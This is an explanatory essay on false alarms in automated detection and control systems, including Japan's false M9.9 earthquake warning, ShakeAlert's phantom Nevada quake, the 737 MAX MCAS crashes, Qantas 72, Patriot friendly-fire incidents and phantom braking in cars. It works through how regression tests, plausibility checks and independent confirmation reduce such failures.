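At about 12:38 p.m. on 16 October 2026, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake occurred near Russia's Kamchatka peninsula, roughly 160 kilometres below the surface. Two minutes later, the Japan Meteorological Agency warned people from Hokkaido in the north to the Chubu region in central Japan to expect strong shaking. Its system had calculated a magnitude of 9.9 and placed the earthquake in the Kuril Islands, much closer to Japan.

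The system had forecast shaking of up to 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale (梅林, 2026, *緊急地震速報発表→すぐ取り消し 震度7予測も、実際は震度1 アラートに困惑の声*). The strongest shaking measured in Japan, in the city of Hakodate, was level 1, which is barely noticeable indoors. The agency withdrew the warning after about eight minutes. Its rules normally allow this only when something other than an earthquake, such as lightning, has set off the system.

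*緊急地震速報の過大予測、2020年の再発防止機能が働かず 気象庁が謝罪* (春夏冬, 2026) compares in detail the three statements the agency published that day. At 2 p.m. the agency did not yet know the cause. At 5:30 p.m. it explained that the system had calculated the magnitude using a point in the Pacific even farther east than Kamchatka, but had forecast the shaking using a point near the Kuril Islands, neither of which was the real epicentre.

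A simplified formula shows why this matters. A system can estimate magnitude from the ground motion A at a station and the station's distance R from the earthquake:

magnitude = log A + b log R + c

where b and c are constants and the logarithms are to base 10. The more distant the earthquake, the larger it must have been to produce the same motion. To forecast the motion at a distance r, the system reverses the calculation:

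log (forecast motion) = magnitude − b log r − c

Putting the first formula into the second gives

forecast motion = A × (R / r)^b

If both steps use the same epicentre, R and r are equal for that station, and the forecast there equals the motion the station measured. This is true however wrong the epicentre is, because the error in the magnitude cancels the error in the distance. If the magnitude is calculated from a distant epicentre and the forecast from a nearer one, the errors don't cancel. If b is 1.7 and R is five times r, the forecast is about 15 times too strong.

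The two epicentres made the forecast worse than the magnitude alone would have, but they do not explain the magnitude. In this simplified formula, the distance R would have to be nearly 60 times too large to add three units, which is impossible on Earth for an earthquake that was already so far away. The agency also said that the system had applied a formula meant for earthquakes in and around Japan to a very distant one, which probably accounts for much of the error.

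At 10:40 p.m. the agency added that a safeguard had not been working. The system should have ignored stations more than 700 kilometres from the epicentre when it calculated the magnitude. The agency had introduced this limit after a very similar false warning six years earlier.

On 30 July 2020, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck near Torishima, a remote island south of Tokyo. The system placed it off the Boso peninsula, close to Tokyo, and estimated a magnitude of 7.3. The agency warned people in 15 prefectures, but no station recorded even level 1 shaking. 気象庁's *緊急地震速報の緊急的な改善策の実施について* (2020) explains that the system had used a reading from Hahajima, an island more than 800 kilometres from the wrong epicentre. The strong motion there was consistent with an earthquake near Torishima, but one near Tokyo would have had to be much larger to produce it.

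Naoki Hayashimoto, who worked at the agency, described the underlying fault in a conference abstract. The software had wrongly matched an epicentre calculated by an older method with a reading from Hahajima produced by a newer one. *2020年の緊急地震速報発表状況について* (林元, 2020) adds that the same matching step had caused an excessive warning in January 2018. So the agency had known for years that its system could combine results that did not fit together. The 700-kilometre limit, in force from 7 September 2020, blocked the most harmful consequence but did not make the system use a single epicentre throughout.

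The agency finished its repairs on 17 November 2026. According to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*, a programming defect had allowed the two calculations to use different epicentres, and a human error during a system update had let in the distant data that the limit should have excluded.

The false warning would not have happened without the error in the update. On the evening of 16 October, engineers restored the limit, ran the day's earthquake through the system again and found that it no longer produced a warning. As far as the agency's account shows, the other defect was still there, so the limit alone was enough to stop it from causing a warning. It is less clear whether the update error would have caused a warning without the other defect.

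### Ordinary faults and ordinary repairs

The agency could have run that evening's test just as easily after the faulty update. Software engineers call this a regression test. After every change, they rerun the inputs that once caused a failure to check that the old fault has not returned. The recordings from July 2020 would have been an obvious choice. If the update had disabled the limit completely, they would probably have produced the same false warning, on a test computer instead of on millions of phones.

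Regular tests matter most for safeguards that are seldom needed, because their failures can go unnoticed. Suppose a distance limit fails silently once every ten years on average, and an earthquake that requires it occurs every six years. If nobody tests the limit, it has a 45 percent chance of being out of order when the next earthquake comes. If engineers test it every month and repair any fault at once, the chance drops to about 0.4 percent.

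NORAD needed a similar test for the program it added after 3 June 1980. The engineers sensibly planned to reproduce the fault, but they did so on a system that could still send messages to the Strategic Air Command. If they had disconnected the outgoing lines first, they would have learned that the program did not work, and no one would have been sent to the bombers.

Simple plausibility checks would also have caught some of the false data. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. On 3 June, the Pentagon's display showed 220 of them as already landed, apparently less than half an hour after the first false report of a launch. A short program could have rejected that report. In Japan, the calculated magnitude of 9.9 exceeded that of the largest earthquake on record, the magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile in 1960.

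Such checks can miss errors that look plausible. The magnitude of 7.3 in 2020 was wrong but possible, and the simulated attack of 1979 was designed to be realistic. A check can also suppress a true alarm. If a system sent no warning whenever it calculated a magnitude above 9.5, it might miss a real magnitude 8.5 earthquake that it had overestimated. It would be safer to repeat the calculation without the most distant stations and send a warning if the new result still called for one.

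Engineers can make all of these repairs without giving the machine any concept of a missile or an earthquake. They can separate tests from live operation, give routine messages their own format, compare outputs with inputs, use the same epicentre in two calculations, and retest the system on past failures after each update. Most of these methods were familiar long before the alerts. NORAD's staff had asked for one of them before November 1979, and the Japanese agency had already installed a safeguard that would have worked.

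It is harder to find every fault before it causes an alarm. The 427M system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. Just 50 hidden faults in a system that size would form 1,225 possible pairs, and some pairs may be dangerous even though each fault is harmless alone. Designers can reduce the danger without finding every pair, as NORAD did when it changed the line-check format and made a whole class of wrong bits harmless. But Brown warned Carter that, despite the repairs, "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert."

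## Independent confirmation and how it breaks down

Engineers cannot find every fault before it causes an alarm, but they can require a second source to agree before anyone acts. The second source is independent if it does not fail for the same reasons as the first. In November 1979 and June 1980, American computers indicated missile attacks, but officers could dismiss the warnings within minutes, largely because the satellites and radars showed no missiles.

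### Infrared satellites and radar

The American warning system's satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and its radars detect the missile's echo. Hart and Goldwater call this use of two physical signals "dual phenomenology" and describe it as a fundamental design feature that provides a cross-check when data are ambiguous. The two signals have few harmless causes in common. Sunlit clouds can look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but a radar would not track them as missiles. The Moon, which returned radar echoes in 1960, does not look like a rocket launch to a satellite.

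The senators describe a looser practice than the rule often given in popular accounts, which is that satellites and radar must both detect an attack before anyone responds. In June 1980, the Strategic Air Command sent crews to their bombers before any sensor had confirmed the report. Confirmation mattered more for the later steps, which only senior leaders could order.

The command posts also had a second check for missiles launched from submarines. The satellites and the newer PAVE PAWS coastal radars sent their data directly to all four posts, and NORAD, one of the four, sent its own analysis to the other three. Those three could therefore compare NORAD's calculation with their own. This protected them against an error in NORAD's computers but not against a faulty sensor, because both calculations used the same readings.

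### A second view of the missile fields

The Soviet Union apparently added a different kind of check after reflected sunlight set off its satellite alarm in 1983. According to Forden and colleagues, the next year it began keeping one early-warning satellite over the eastern Atlantic, in a geostationary orbit like those of the American DSP satellites. The older Soviet satellites watched from high above northern Europe. A cloud that acts as a mirror sends most of the light in one direction, so at least one of the two views of the American missile fields would always be free of such reflections.

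The new satellite is only weak evidence that sunlight caused the alarm, because the Soviet Union had other reasons to want a backup.

Forden returned to the problem in Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008), named after America's newer infrared satellites. One of them photographed a rocket launch from California in November 2006, when the sun, the Earth and the satellite were almost in line. Clouds near the Earth's edge were much brighter than in a similar picture taken at noon. Forden thought a storm front crossing the edge might cause a false alarm if the sun lit up one thundercloud after another. The satellites probably take pictures at least once a second, which makes it harder to mistake clouds for a missile's path, but he advised against relying on that and preferred a second satellite.

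Whether two sources are independent depends on the cause of the error. Two satellites viewing from different angles are independent if the cause is a mirror-like reflection, but not if it is the heat of a large explosion, which both would detect. A radar would be a better check in that case. Neither a second satellite nor a radar would help if faulty software in a shared command centre generated the false missiles.

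### The arithmetic of agreement

If several sources raise false alarms independently, the probability that they all do so at once is the product of their separate probabilities. The detector in the earlier example made 10 million checks a year and raised about 10,000 false alarms and 99 true ones. If an alarm required two such detectors to agree, and their errors were independent, there would be only about 10 false alarms a year. The pair would still detect 98 of the 100 events, so about 91 percent of the alarms would be true. A single detector with its threshold raised until it produced 10 false alarms a year would detect only 75 of the events.

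A shared fault can remove most of this benefit. If something set off both detectors together once in 10,000 checks, it would add about 1,000 false alarms a year, and precision would fall to about 9 percent. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several seemingly separate sources wrong together.

Suppose five seismic stations watch the same area, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering falsely in any ten-second window. If they are independent, the probability that all five do so in the same window is

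(1/1,000)^5 = 1 in 10^15

which is about once in 317 million years. Now suppose three of the stations send their data through one communications link, which fails once in 10,000 windows and makes all three appear to detect shaking. The other two must still trigger by chance, so the probability becomes approximately

1/10,000 × (1/1,000)^2 = 1 in 10^10

or once in about 3,200 years. The shared link makes a false agreement 100,000 times as likely, even though it is ten times as reliable as any one station. To make no more difference than chance does, it would have to fail only once in a billion windows, which is how often three independent stations would trigger falsely together. A network with 1,000 such groups of stations could expect a false agreement about every three years, instead of every 317,000 years.

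Requiring every station to agree also causes misses. If each station detects 90 percent of the relevant earthquakes, and they miss them independently, all five will detect only 59 percent. Engineers therefore often accept agreement among most of the stations:

| Stations that must agree | Earthquakes detected | False agreement, independent stations | False agreement, three on one link |
|---|---|---|---|
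| 5 of 5 | 59% | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 10^10 |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 5 million |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The probabilities are invented, and a real network chooses among many overlapping groups of stations. But the last column shows how a shared fault and a tolerant rule can combine to cause a false alarm. If four stations must agree and a fault has already triggered three, noise at one more station is enough.

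### The Nevada earthquake that did not happen

At 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake about 23 kilometres east of Carson City, Nevada, although there was no earthquake. It forecast moderate shaking in Carson City in about 7 seconds and light shaking in Reno in about 12. The warning reached phones as far away as San Francisco through the federal Wireless Emergency Alert system, the MyShake app and the phones' own operating systems.

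ShakeAlert's main detection program, EPIC, needs P-wave arrivals from at least four stations, according to McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues in *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (2025). Jeff McGuire, the system's chief scientist, said in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that the stations are about 20 kilometres apart. A passing lorry therefore could not shake four of them. On the morning of the false alarm in Nevada, the system had readings from five stations, on both sides of the border with California.

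In January 2026 USGS published a preliminary account of what had gone wrong:

| Stations | Cause of the false reading |
|---|---|
| Three | Malfunctioning communications between Reno and the processing centres |
| One | A broken seismometer |
| One | Local noise in a city |

The five stations therefore triggered from only three separate causes, although the rule requires four stations. City noise often triggers seismometers, but USGS noted that it is rarely strong enough to matter. Because three stations were already wrong for the same reason, only one more was needed to satisfy the rule, and two more triggered.

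An earlier article, Graff's (2025) *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, reported preliminary findings from the Nevada Seismological Laboratory that a faulty power system at one station had played a part. Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, said the malfunctioning station had caused data transmission problems and that the system should have discarded the bad data. The USGS account does not mention the power fault, which may have led to the communications fault.

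Lux also said this was the first time ShakeAlert had mistakenly sent a warning since public alerts began in October 2019. That is a good record if alerts are judged by whether an earthquake occurred. It is also consistent with the arithmetic, since a shared fault may go unnoticed for years until another station happens to trigger at the same time.

Five members of Congress wrote to USGS to ask why several stations would report shaking when there was none, and what safeguards check unusual readings before an alert goes out (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). USGS replied in January that the safeguards existed but "proved insufficient". It promised to change how the software recognises and handles false triggers, without slowing detection. Operators had already temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations.

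USGS appears to have published no fuller explanation since, and has not said which changes it has made. Its scientists knew of the general problem. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, published in April 2026, lists the handling of false triggers among the weaknesses revealed by the Cape Mendocino earthquake, which happened a year before the Nevada alert. In June 2026 ShakeAlert warned more than a million people of a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake (CBS News, *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*, 2026). That alert shows that the system was still detecting earthquakes, but not whether it would now reject the readings from Nevada.

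The software could compare when signals arrive at different stations. A real P-wave takes about three seconds to travel 20 kilometres, while a broken link may affect all its stations at the same instant. USGS has not published the timings, so it is unclear whether this check would have worked. The software could also treat a station's silence as evidence against an earthquake. If a nearby working station would detect 90 percent of such earthquakes, its silence reduces the odds of a real one about tenfold. Three silent stations would reduce the odds about a thousandfold if they were independent, though the system would have to wait until the waves should have reached them.

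A stricter filter may also reject signals from a real earthquake, and engineers have few records of large earthquakes to test it on. *Improving Detections by Reducing Problematic Triggers*, a conference abstract about EPIC, explains that most of these records are old, foreign or from outside the network, so they come from different sets of stations than ShakeAlert uses now.

### Seconds lost to an earthquake

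Waiting for another station takes time because the waves have to reach it. Suppose stations stand on a square grid, and an earthquake begins 10 kilometres below the centre of one square. If P-waves travel at 6 kilometres per second, they reach the stations after these times:

| Distance between stations | Fourth station | Fifth station | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 2.9 seconds | 5.5 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
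| 60 km | 7.3 seconds | 15.9 seconds | 8.6 seconds |

During the extra 8.6 seconds, the damaging S-waves travel another 34 kilometres, and everyone in that band loses their warning. McGuire and colleagues cite an estimate that people need 5 to 15 seconds to drop to the ground, take cover and hold on. In a sparse network, waiting for one more station to confirm the earthquake could use up all of that time.

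A real earthquake in the same part of Nevada shows how little time there is to spare when issuing a warning. The magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 63 kilometres east of Carson City on 9 December 2024. ShakeAlert estimated its magnitude correctly and its location to within about 5 kilometres, but did not send the first message until 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began. At 4 kilometres per second, the S-waves had travelled about 65 kilometres by then, so they were arriving in Carson City as the system issued its warning.

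More stations make confirmation faster because the waves reach several of them sooner. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Nevada laboratory and USGS were planning to extend ShakeAlert to the state, with a request to Congress for construction money in the 2028 fiscal year. New stations would also add shared data links, so the gain in reliability would depend on how the data travel as well as on the number of stations.

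ShakeAlert partly avoids the delay by sending the first alert only to places within 100 kilometres of the epicentre, then waiting five seconds before extending it. People close to the earthquake need the alert immediately, while those farther away have time to wait for the later estimate, which is usually better. In May 2023, the first estimate for an earthquake near Prattville, California, was magnitude 6.4. Five seconds later it was 5.5, and the pause had prevented an unnecessary emergency alert in Sacramento.

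The pause works only if later data correct the error. In the Nevada false alert, the magnitude estimate stayed at 5.9 from the first message to the last. San Francisco is far more than 100 kilometres from Carson City, so the false detection apparently lasted through the pause.

Some false alerts are worth accepting to avoid misses. The Los Angeles Times (2019) explained the study by Minson and colleagues in everyday terms. A typical place in California feels an earthquake about twice in ten years, and a system with an excellent chance of warning of both would probably also send four false warnings, so only a third of its warnings would be true. Minson called this "a small price to pay" where a warning could do a lot of good, for example by slowing a train before it derails.

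### Minutes lost to a missile attack

Missile warning allows minutes for confirmation, but decisions also take longer. Forden and colleagues estimate that radars around the Soviet Union might have given its leaders 15 minutes to decide what to do, and that satellites might have extended this to 30. Leaders who insisted on radar confirmation, to avoid starting a nuclear war over a reflection, would have lost about half their time.

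Missiles launched from submarines leave less time because they can start much closer to their targets. Hart and Goldwater add that these missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts before the land-based missiles arrived. If an attacker destroyed the radars, a strict rule requiring satellites and radars to agree would turn a correct satellite warning into a missed attack. A sensible rule would have to treat a radar that reports no missiles differently from one that has stopped reporting.

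The second source also has to be in service. In 2008 Forden noted fears that Russia was not keeping enough satellites in its high northern orbits to maintain both views. With only one view, officers would have to either trust an unconfirmed alarm or ignore the only satellite they had.

### Backups that cannot veto an alarm

A second source can reduce misses or false alarms, depending on how it is used, but the same equipment does not automatically do both. It reduces misses when it serves as a backup that keeps the system working if the main source fails, and it reduces false alarms when it serves as confirmation, because one source can then overrule another.

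ShakeAlert also gets data from about 950 satellite-positioning stations, which measure how far the ground has moved. These data travel over largely separate lines, and they arrived normally during the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake in 2019, when communications delays hampered the seismic system. But the program that uses them starts only after the seismic programs have declared an earthquake. McGuire and colleagues explain that it adds its magnitude estimate only if the seismic estimate is at least 6.0 and its own is at least 7.0. It therefore could not have blocked a false detection of magnitude 5.9.

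ShakeAlert runs a second seismic program, FinDer, which uses the strength of shaking instead of the first P-waves. It can correct some of EPIC's mistakes, especially in large earthquakes. But both programs use readings from the seismic network, so a bad link can cause errors in both.

Agreement on one fact may also leave another unconfirmed. EPIC needs four stations to detect an earthquake, but its first magnitude estimate gives more weight to stations with longer recordings. One or two of the four can therefore largely determine the estimated magnitude, and with it the size of the warning.

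### When every source is right about the wrong thing

Japan's magnitude 9.9 warning in October 2026 came from defects in the system's calculations, apparently not from faulty seismometers. The program used two different epicentres, and more stations with the same accurate readings would not have corrected that. A second program with its own way of calculating magnitude might have corrected the error.

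The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 is a harder case. If Russian satellites had also detected the launch, their infrared sensors would have picked up a real burning motor, just as the radars tracked a real rocket. The two sources would have been independent and both correct. Their agreement would have made the alarm more convincing without correcting the mistake, which was to assume that a rocket with this flight path was probably a missile. A third sensor that detected rockets by another method would only have added to the false confidence.

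Multiplying the probabilities of false triggers assumes that a false alarm from one source doesn't make a false alarm from another more likely. That assumption holds for electrical noise or a stray reflection, but it fails when one harmless object produces all the signals, because each sensor then detects the object almost every time. Two sensors that each have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 on ordinary days may both have a rate close to 100 percent on the day of a research launch.

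The launch notification would have been the useful confirmation in 1995 because it gave the rocket's owner and purpose, which neither heat nor radar echoes could show. Engineers could program a narrow system to compare the time and place of each detection with a list of announced launches, so even this check need not require general intelligence. But someone has to realise that such a list is needed, and an attacker could announce a research flight to disguise a missile.

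Confirmation can therefore replace understanding when false alarms come from broken links, noise or reflections that affect only some of the sources. To reject the Nevada readings, ShakeAlert needed only four stations that could not fail together, not a concept of an earthquake. But if a harmless event looks dangerous on every sensor, adding another sensor cannot replace knowledge of what the event is.

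## When a false detection triggers an action

Some automated systems, such as emergency brakes, aircraft flight controls and air-defence missiles, can respond to a detection within seconds, before anyone has time to confirm it. A response to a false detection can itself cause harm.

### From informing to acting

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides and acts alone. Four broader levels are enough for the cases here:

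| Level | Example | Result of a false detection if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | An earthquake alert on a phone | A distraction |
| Recommends | A cockpit instruction to climb away from another aircraft | Nothing, unless the pilots follow it |
| Acts unless stopped | A missile battery in automatic mode | A launch |
| Acts at once | Emergency braking in a car | Sudden braking |

A system's level of automation on paper may differ from its level in practice. Suppose a missile battery gives its operator ten seconds to stop a launch, but checking the target takes a minute. In practice, the battery launches before anyone can finish checking the target. Similarly, a recommendation that people always follow is little different from an automatic action.

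The harm also depends on the machine's authority (how far it can move the controls), how quickly damage follows, and whether anyone can undo the action. The three Metrolink trains that stopped for the Julian earthquake could start again, and the bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980 could switch them off. Because such responses do little harm when the alarm is false, even weak evidence can justify them. A missile strike on an airliner cannot be undone, so the evidence for firing has to be far stronger.

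### The Boeing 737 MAX

The engines of the 737 MAX are larger and sit farther forward than those of earlier 737s, which tends to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is already high. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted immediately on the reading of a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft carried two.

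On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a left-hand angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had miscalibrated it. When the crew retracted the flaps, the automated system MCAS began to push the nose down. Each activation could turn the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds after they let go. The captain countered it more than 20 times. About 11 minutes after take-off, the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea and all 189 people on board died.

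Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Its left sensor had jumped to about 75 degrees while the other read about 15. No airliner normally climbs at close to 75 degrees, so a simple limit on plausible values could have rejected that reading. Such a limit might not have caught the smaller error on the Lion Air flight, but comparing the two sensors would have caught both errors.

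Boeing had limited how far each activation could move the stabiliser, but not the number of activations. The stabiliser could turn less than 5 degrees nose-down in total, so two uncorrected activations would have moved it almost to its limit.

Pilots could also override MCAS with two switches that cut the electric power to the stabiliser. Another crew had used them on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and had assumed in its safety analysis that crews would respond correctly within a few seconds. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, which stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser where MCAS had moved it. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn, and MCAS activated once more after the electric power came back on.

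American regulators approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong. Switching MCAS off works because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

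### Qantas flight 72

With a third sensor, a system can use two good readings to reject a bad one. The Airbus A330 has three air data inertial reference units, which send its computers measurements such as speed, altitude and angle of attack. On 7 October 2008, one of these units failed on Qantas flight 72 from Singapore to Perth.

The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of the three units supplying its flight data began to send intermittent wrong values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down in response to spikes in the angle of attack data, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). The ATSB had found earlier in the investigation that the other two units worked correctly throughout.

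The computers compared readings from the three units. If one reading jumped away from the others, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then returned to the current reading. This removed a single brief spike, but if a second spike was under way when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as real. The report, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, calls the method "generally very effective" and gives QF72 as the only known case in over 28 million flight hours where its weakness led to a pitch-down.

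The command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reported, but it threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. The crew landed at Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia, and nobody died. Airbus later redesigned the method.

Only the software could have prevented the first injuries, because they happened before a pilot could have understood the situation and overridden the command. The command was brief, which helped keep a false reading from destroying the aircraft.

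Even a good record over 28 million hours can also reveal little about a rare combination of inputs. Investigators found two other occasions when a unit had behaved in a similar way without upsetting the flight. The danger arose only when a faulty unit produced spikes with a particular spacing. Engineers could have found the weakness by feeding the software artificial spikes with many different spacings, which takes far less time than waiting for the dangerous pattern to occur in flight.

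### The Airbus A320 and its software recall

On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down on JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark. The movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from France's air accident investigators, BEA. The aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth air, according to the American preliminary report summarised in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, and 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries. The pilots diverted to Tampa.

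The airline blamed one of the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilots and autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. According to its maintenance report, quoted by AeroInside, the autopilot stayed on throughout. Airbus said intense solar radiation could corrupt data in these computers. A charged particle can change a bit in a computer's memory, causing the same kind of error as the faulty chip that turned 0s into 2s at NORAD.

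Whether this happened on flight 1230 is disputed. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* describes a lawsuit in which passengers point out that the French notice mentions a switchover between two ELACs but not radiation. They allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring problem with such switchovers. The explanations may be compatible, because corrupted data could have caused the switchover. But if the switchover alone moved the controls, there was a malfunction but no false detection, and comparing sensors would not have helped.

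In late November, before that question was answered, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to replace the affected ELACs with serviceable ones. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* quotes the agency's concern that an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, overstress the aircraft's structure. Airbus's alert covered about 6,000 aircraft, most of which needed only a few hours' work to restore the previous software version.

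The recall was itself based on uncertain evidence. The agency knew of one event, in which no one died, and Airbus had only proposed a cause. The recall was still easy to justify because the worst outcome was the loss of an airliner, while the remedy was cheap and reversible. The decision would have been harder without an earlier version of the software to go back to.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

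During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Patriot is a ground-based system that uses radar to find targets and missiles to destroy them. Its main task in Iraq was to intercept ballistic missiles, but batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Just before midnight Greenwich time on 22 March, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile. The Register (2004) reports that the British Ministry of Defence linked the error to a failure of the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" system, which answers coded radio queries from friendly forces. The Patriot's classification criteria were also broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than just the few types that Iraq might have had.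 The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It also described the Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but the 30 days of fighting involved only nine engagements of enemy missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

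When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, a missing reply to the radio query is not enough to identify an enemy. Suppose the identification system failed on one friendly aircraft in 100, and enemy missiles never replied. By Bayes' rule, silence would raise the odds of an enemy a hundredfold, from about 1:4,000 to about 1:40, so most silent objects would still be friendly. The object's speed and path would have to supply the rest of the evidence, and the broad criteria weakened that evidence.

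The American batteries engaged 11 targets, nine of which were real missiles, a precision of 82 percent. The board estimated that Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so two mistaken engagements are a tiny false-alarm rate. These figures would be excellent for a hospital alarm, but they were unacceptable for a missile system because each false detection could kill a crew.

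The Army also could not simply have switched the batteries off. The nine enemy missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces, and commanders feared chemical warheads. Operators have only minutes to respond to a ballistic missile, so a rule requiring lengthy human approval could have prevented successful interceptions.

The crew can respond more mildly to a suspected anti-radiation missile by turning off the radar, because such a missile follows the radar's signal. This leaves the battery blind for a time and may not defeat a missile that has stored the radar's position, but the crew can turn the radar back on if the object proves to be a friendly aircraft.

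The board recommended more operator control, better links with other air-defence systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. More control would also require different training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft "have atrophied".

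### Cars that brake for nothing

A car that brakes without cause mainly endangers whoever is behind it. If the driver behind brakes in the same way but starts later, the gap between the two vehicles shrinks by

distance lost = speed lost × reaction delay

If the vehicle behind starts braking 1.5 seconds later, false braking that slows a car by 5 miles per hour (8 km/h) uses up about 3 metres of the gap between them. Slowing by 20 miles per hour uses up 13 metres, and a full stop from 70 miles per hour uses up 47. At 70 miles per hour, a car half a second behind has a gap of only 16 metres, while one two seconds behind has 63. A brief false activation therefore mostly endangers close followers, but a long one leaves little room for anyone. A heavy lorry needs a larger gap because it cannot brake as hard as a car.

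The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has investigated several makes:

| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Reported crashes | Most recent step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Investigation closed, June 2026 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–2026 | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | Recall, May 2026 |
| Freightliner and Western Star lorries, 2017–2022 | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | Investigation upgraded, October 2025 |
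| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–2022 | About 3 million | At least 1,294 | 47 | Software update for some models, July 2026 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2023 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Investigation upgraded, January 2025 |

The table counts reports that may relate to the problem, so it does not give reliable rates. Publicity also affects the counts. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) notes that complaints about Teslas coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage.

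The Tesla complaints concerned cruise control and driver assistance, which are separate from emergency braking. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the pavement. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop or leave their lanes. Tesla had switched from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA found that some of the data matched that change. Tesla updated the software in early 2022, and by 2025 there were only 19 reported incidents. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said it was not ruling out a defect.

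In the Hyundai case, real vehicles could trigger unwanted braking. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), Hyundai had tuned the camera software conservatively, so the cars could brake earlier than drivers expected when another vehicle was near. Some of these activations were probably nuisance alarms rather than false ones, because the other vehicle was there and the software followed its rule. Either kind of alarm can lead the driver behind to run into the suddenly braking car. Four such crashes allegedly injured four people, and Hyundai's remedy was to change the tuning.

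The lorries have the most serious record. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 13 reports with an injury and one with a death. The manufacturer, Daimler, said the vast majority of activations were very short and reduced speed by 5 miles per hour. Reported crashes per vehicle were about ten times as common as for the recalled Hyundais, but the lorries had been on the road for years longer and lorries cover much greater distances. On the same lorry models, OnGuard, a supplier's braking system, had a significantly lower rate of claims than Daimler's own Detroit Assurance. That suggests Daimler could have reduced false braking, unless OnGuard also brakes less often in real emergencies.

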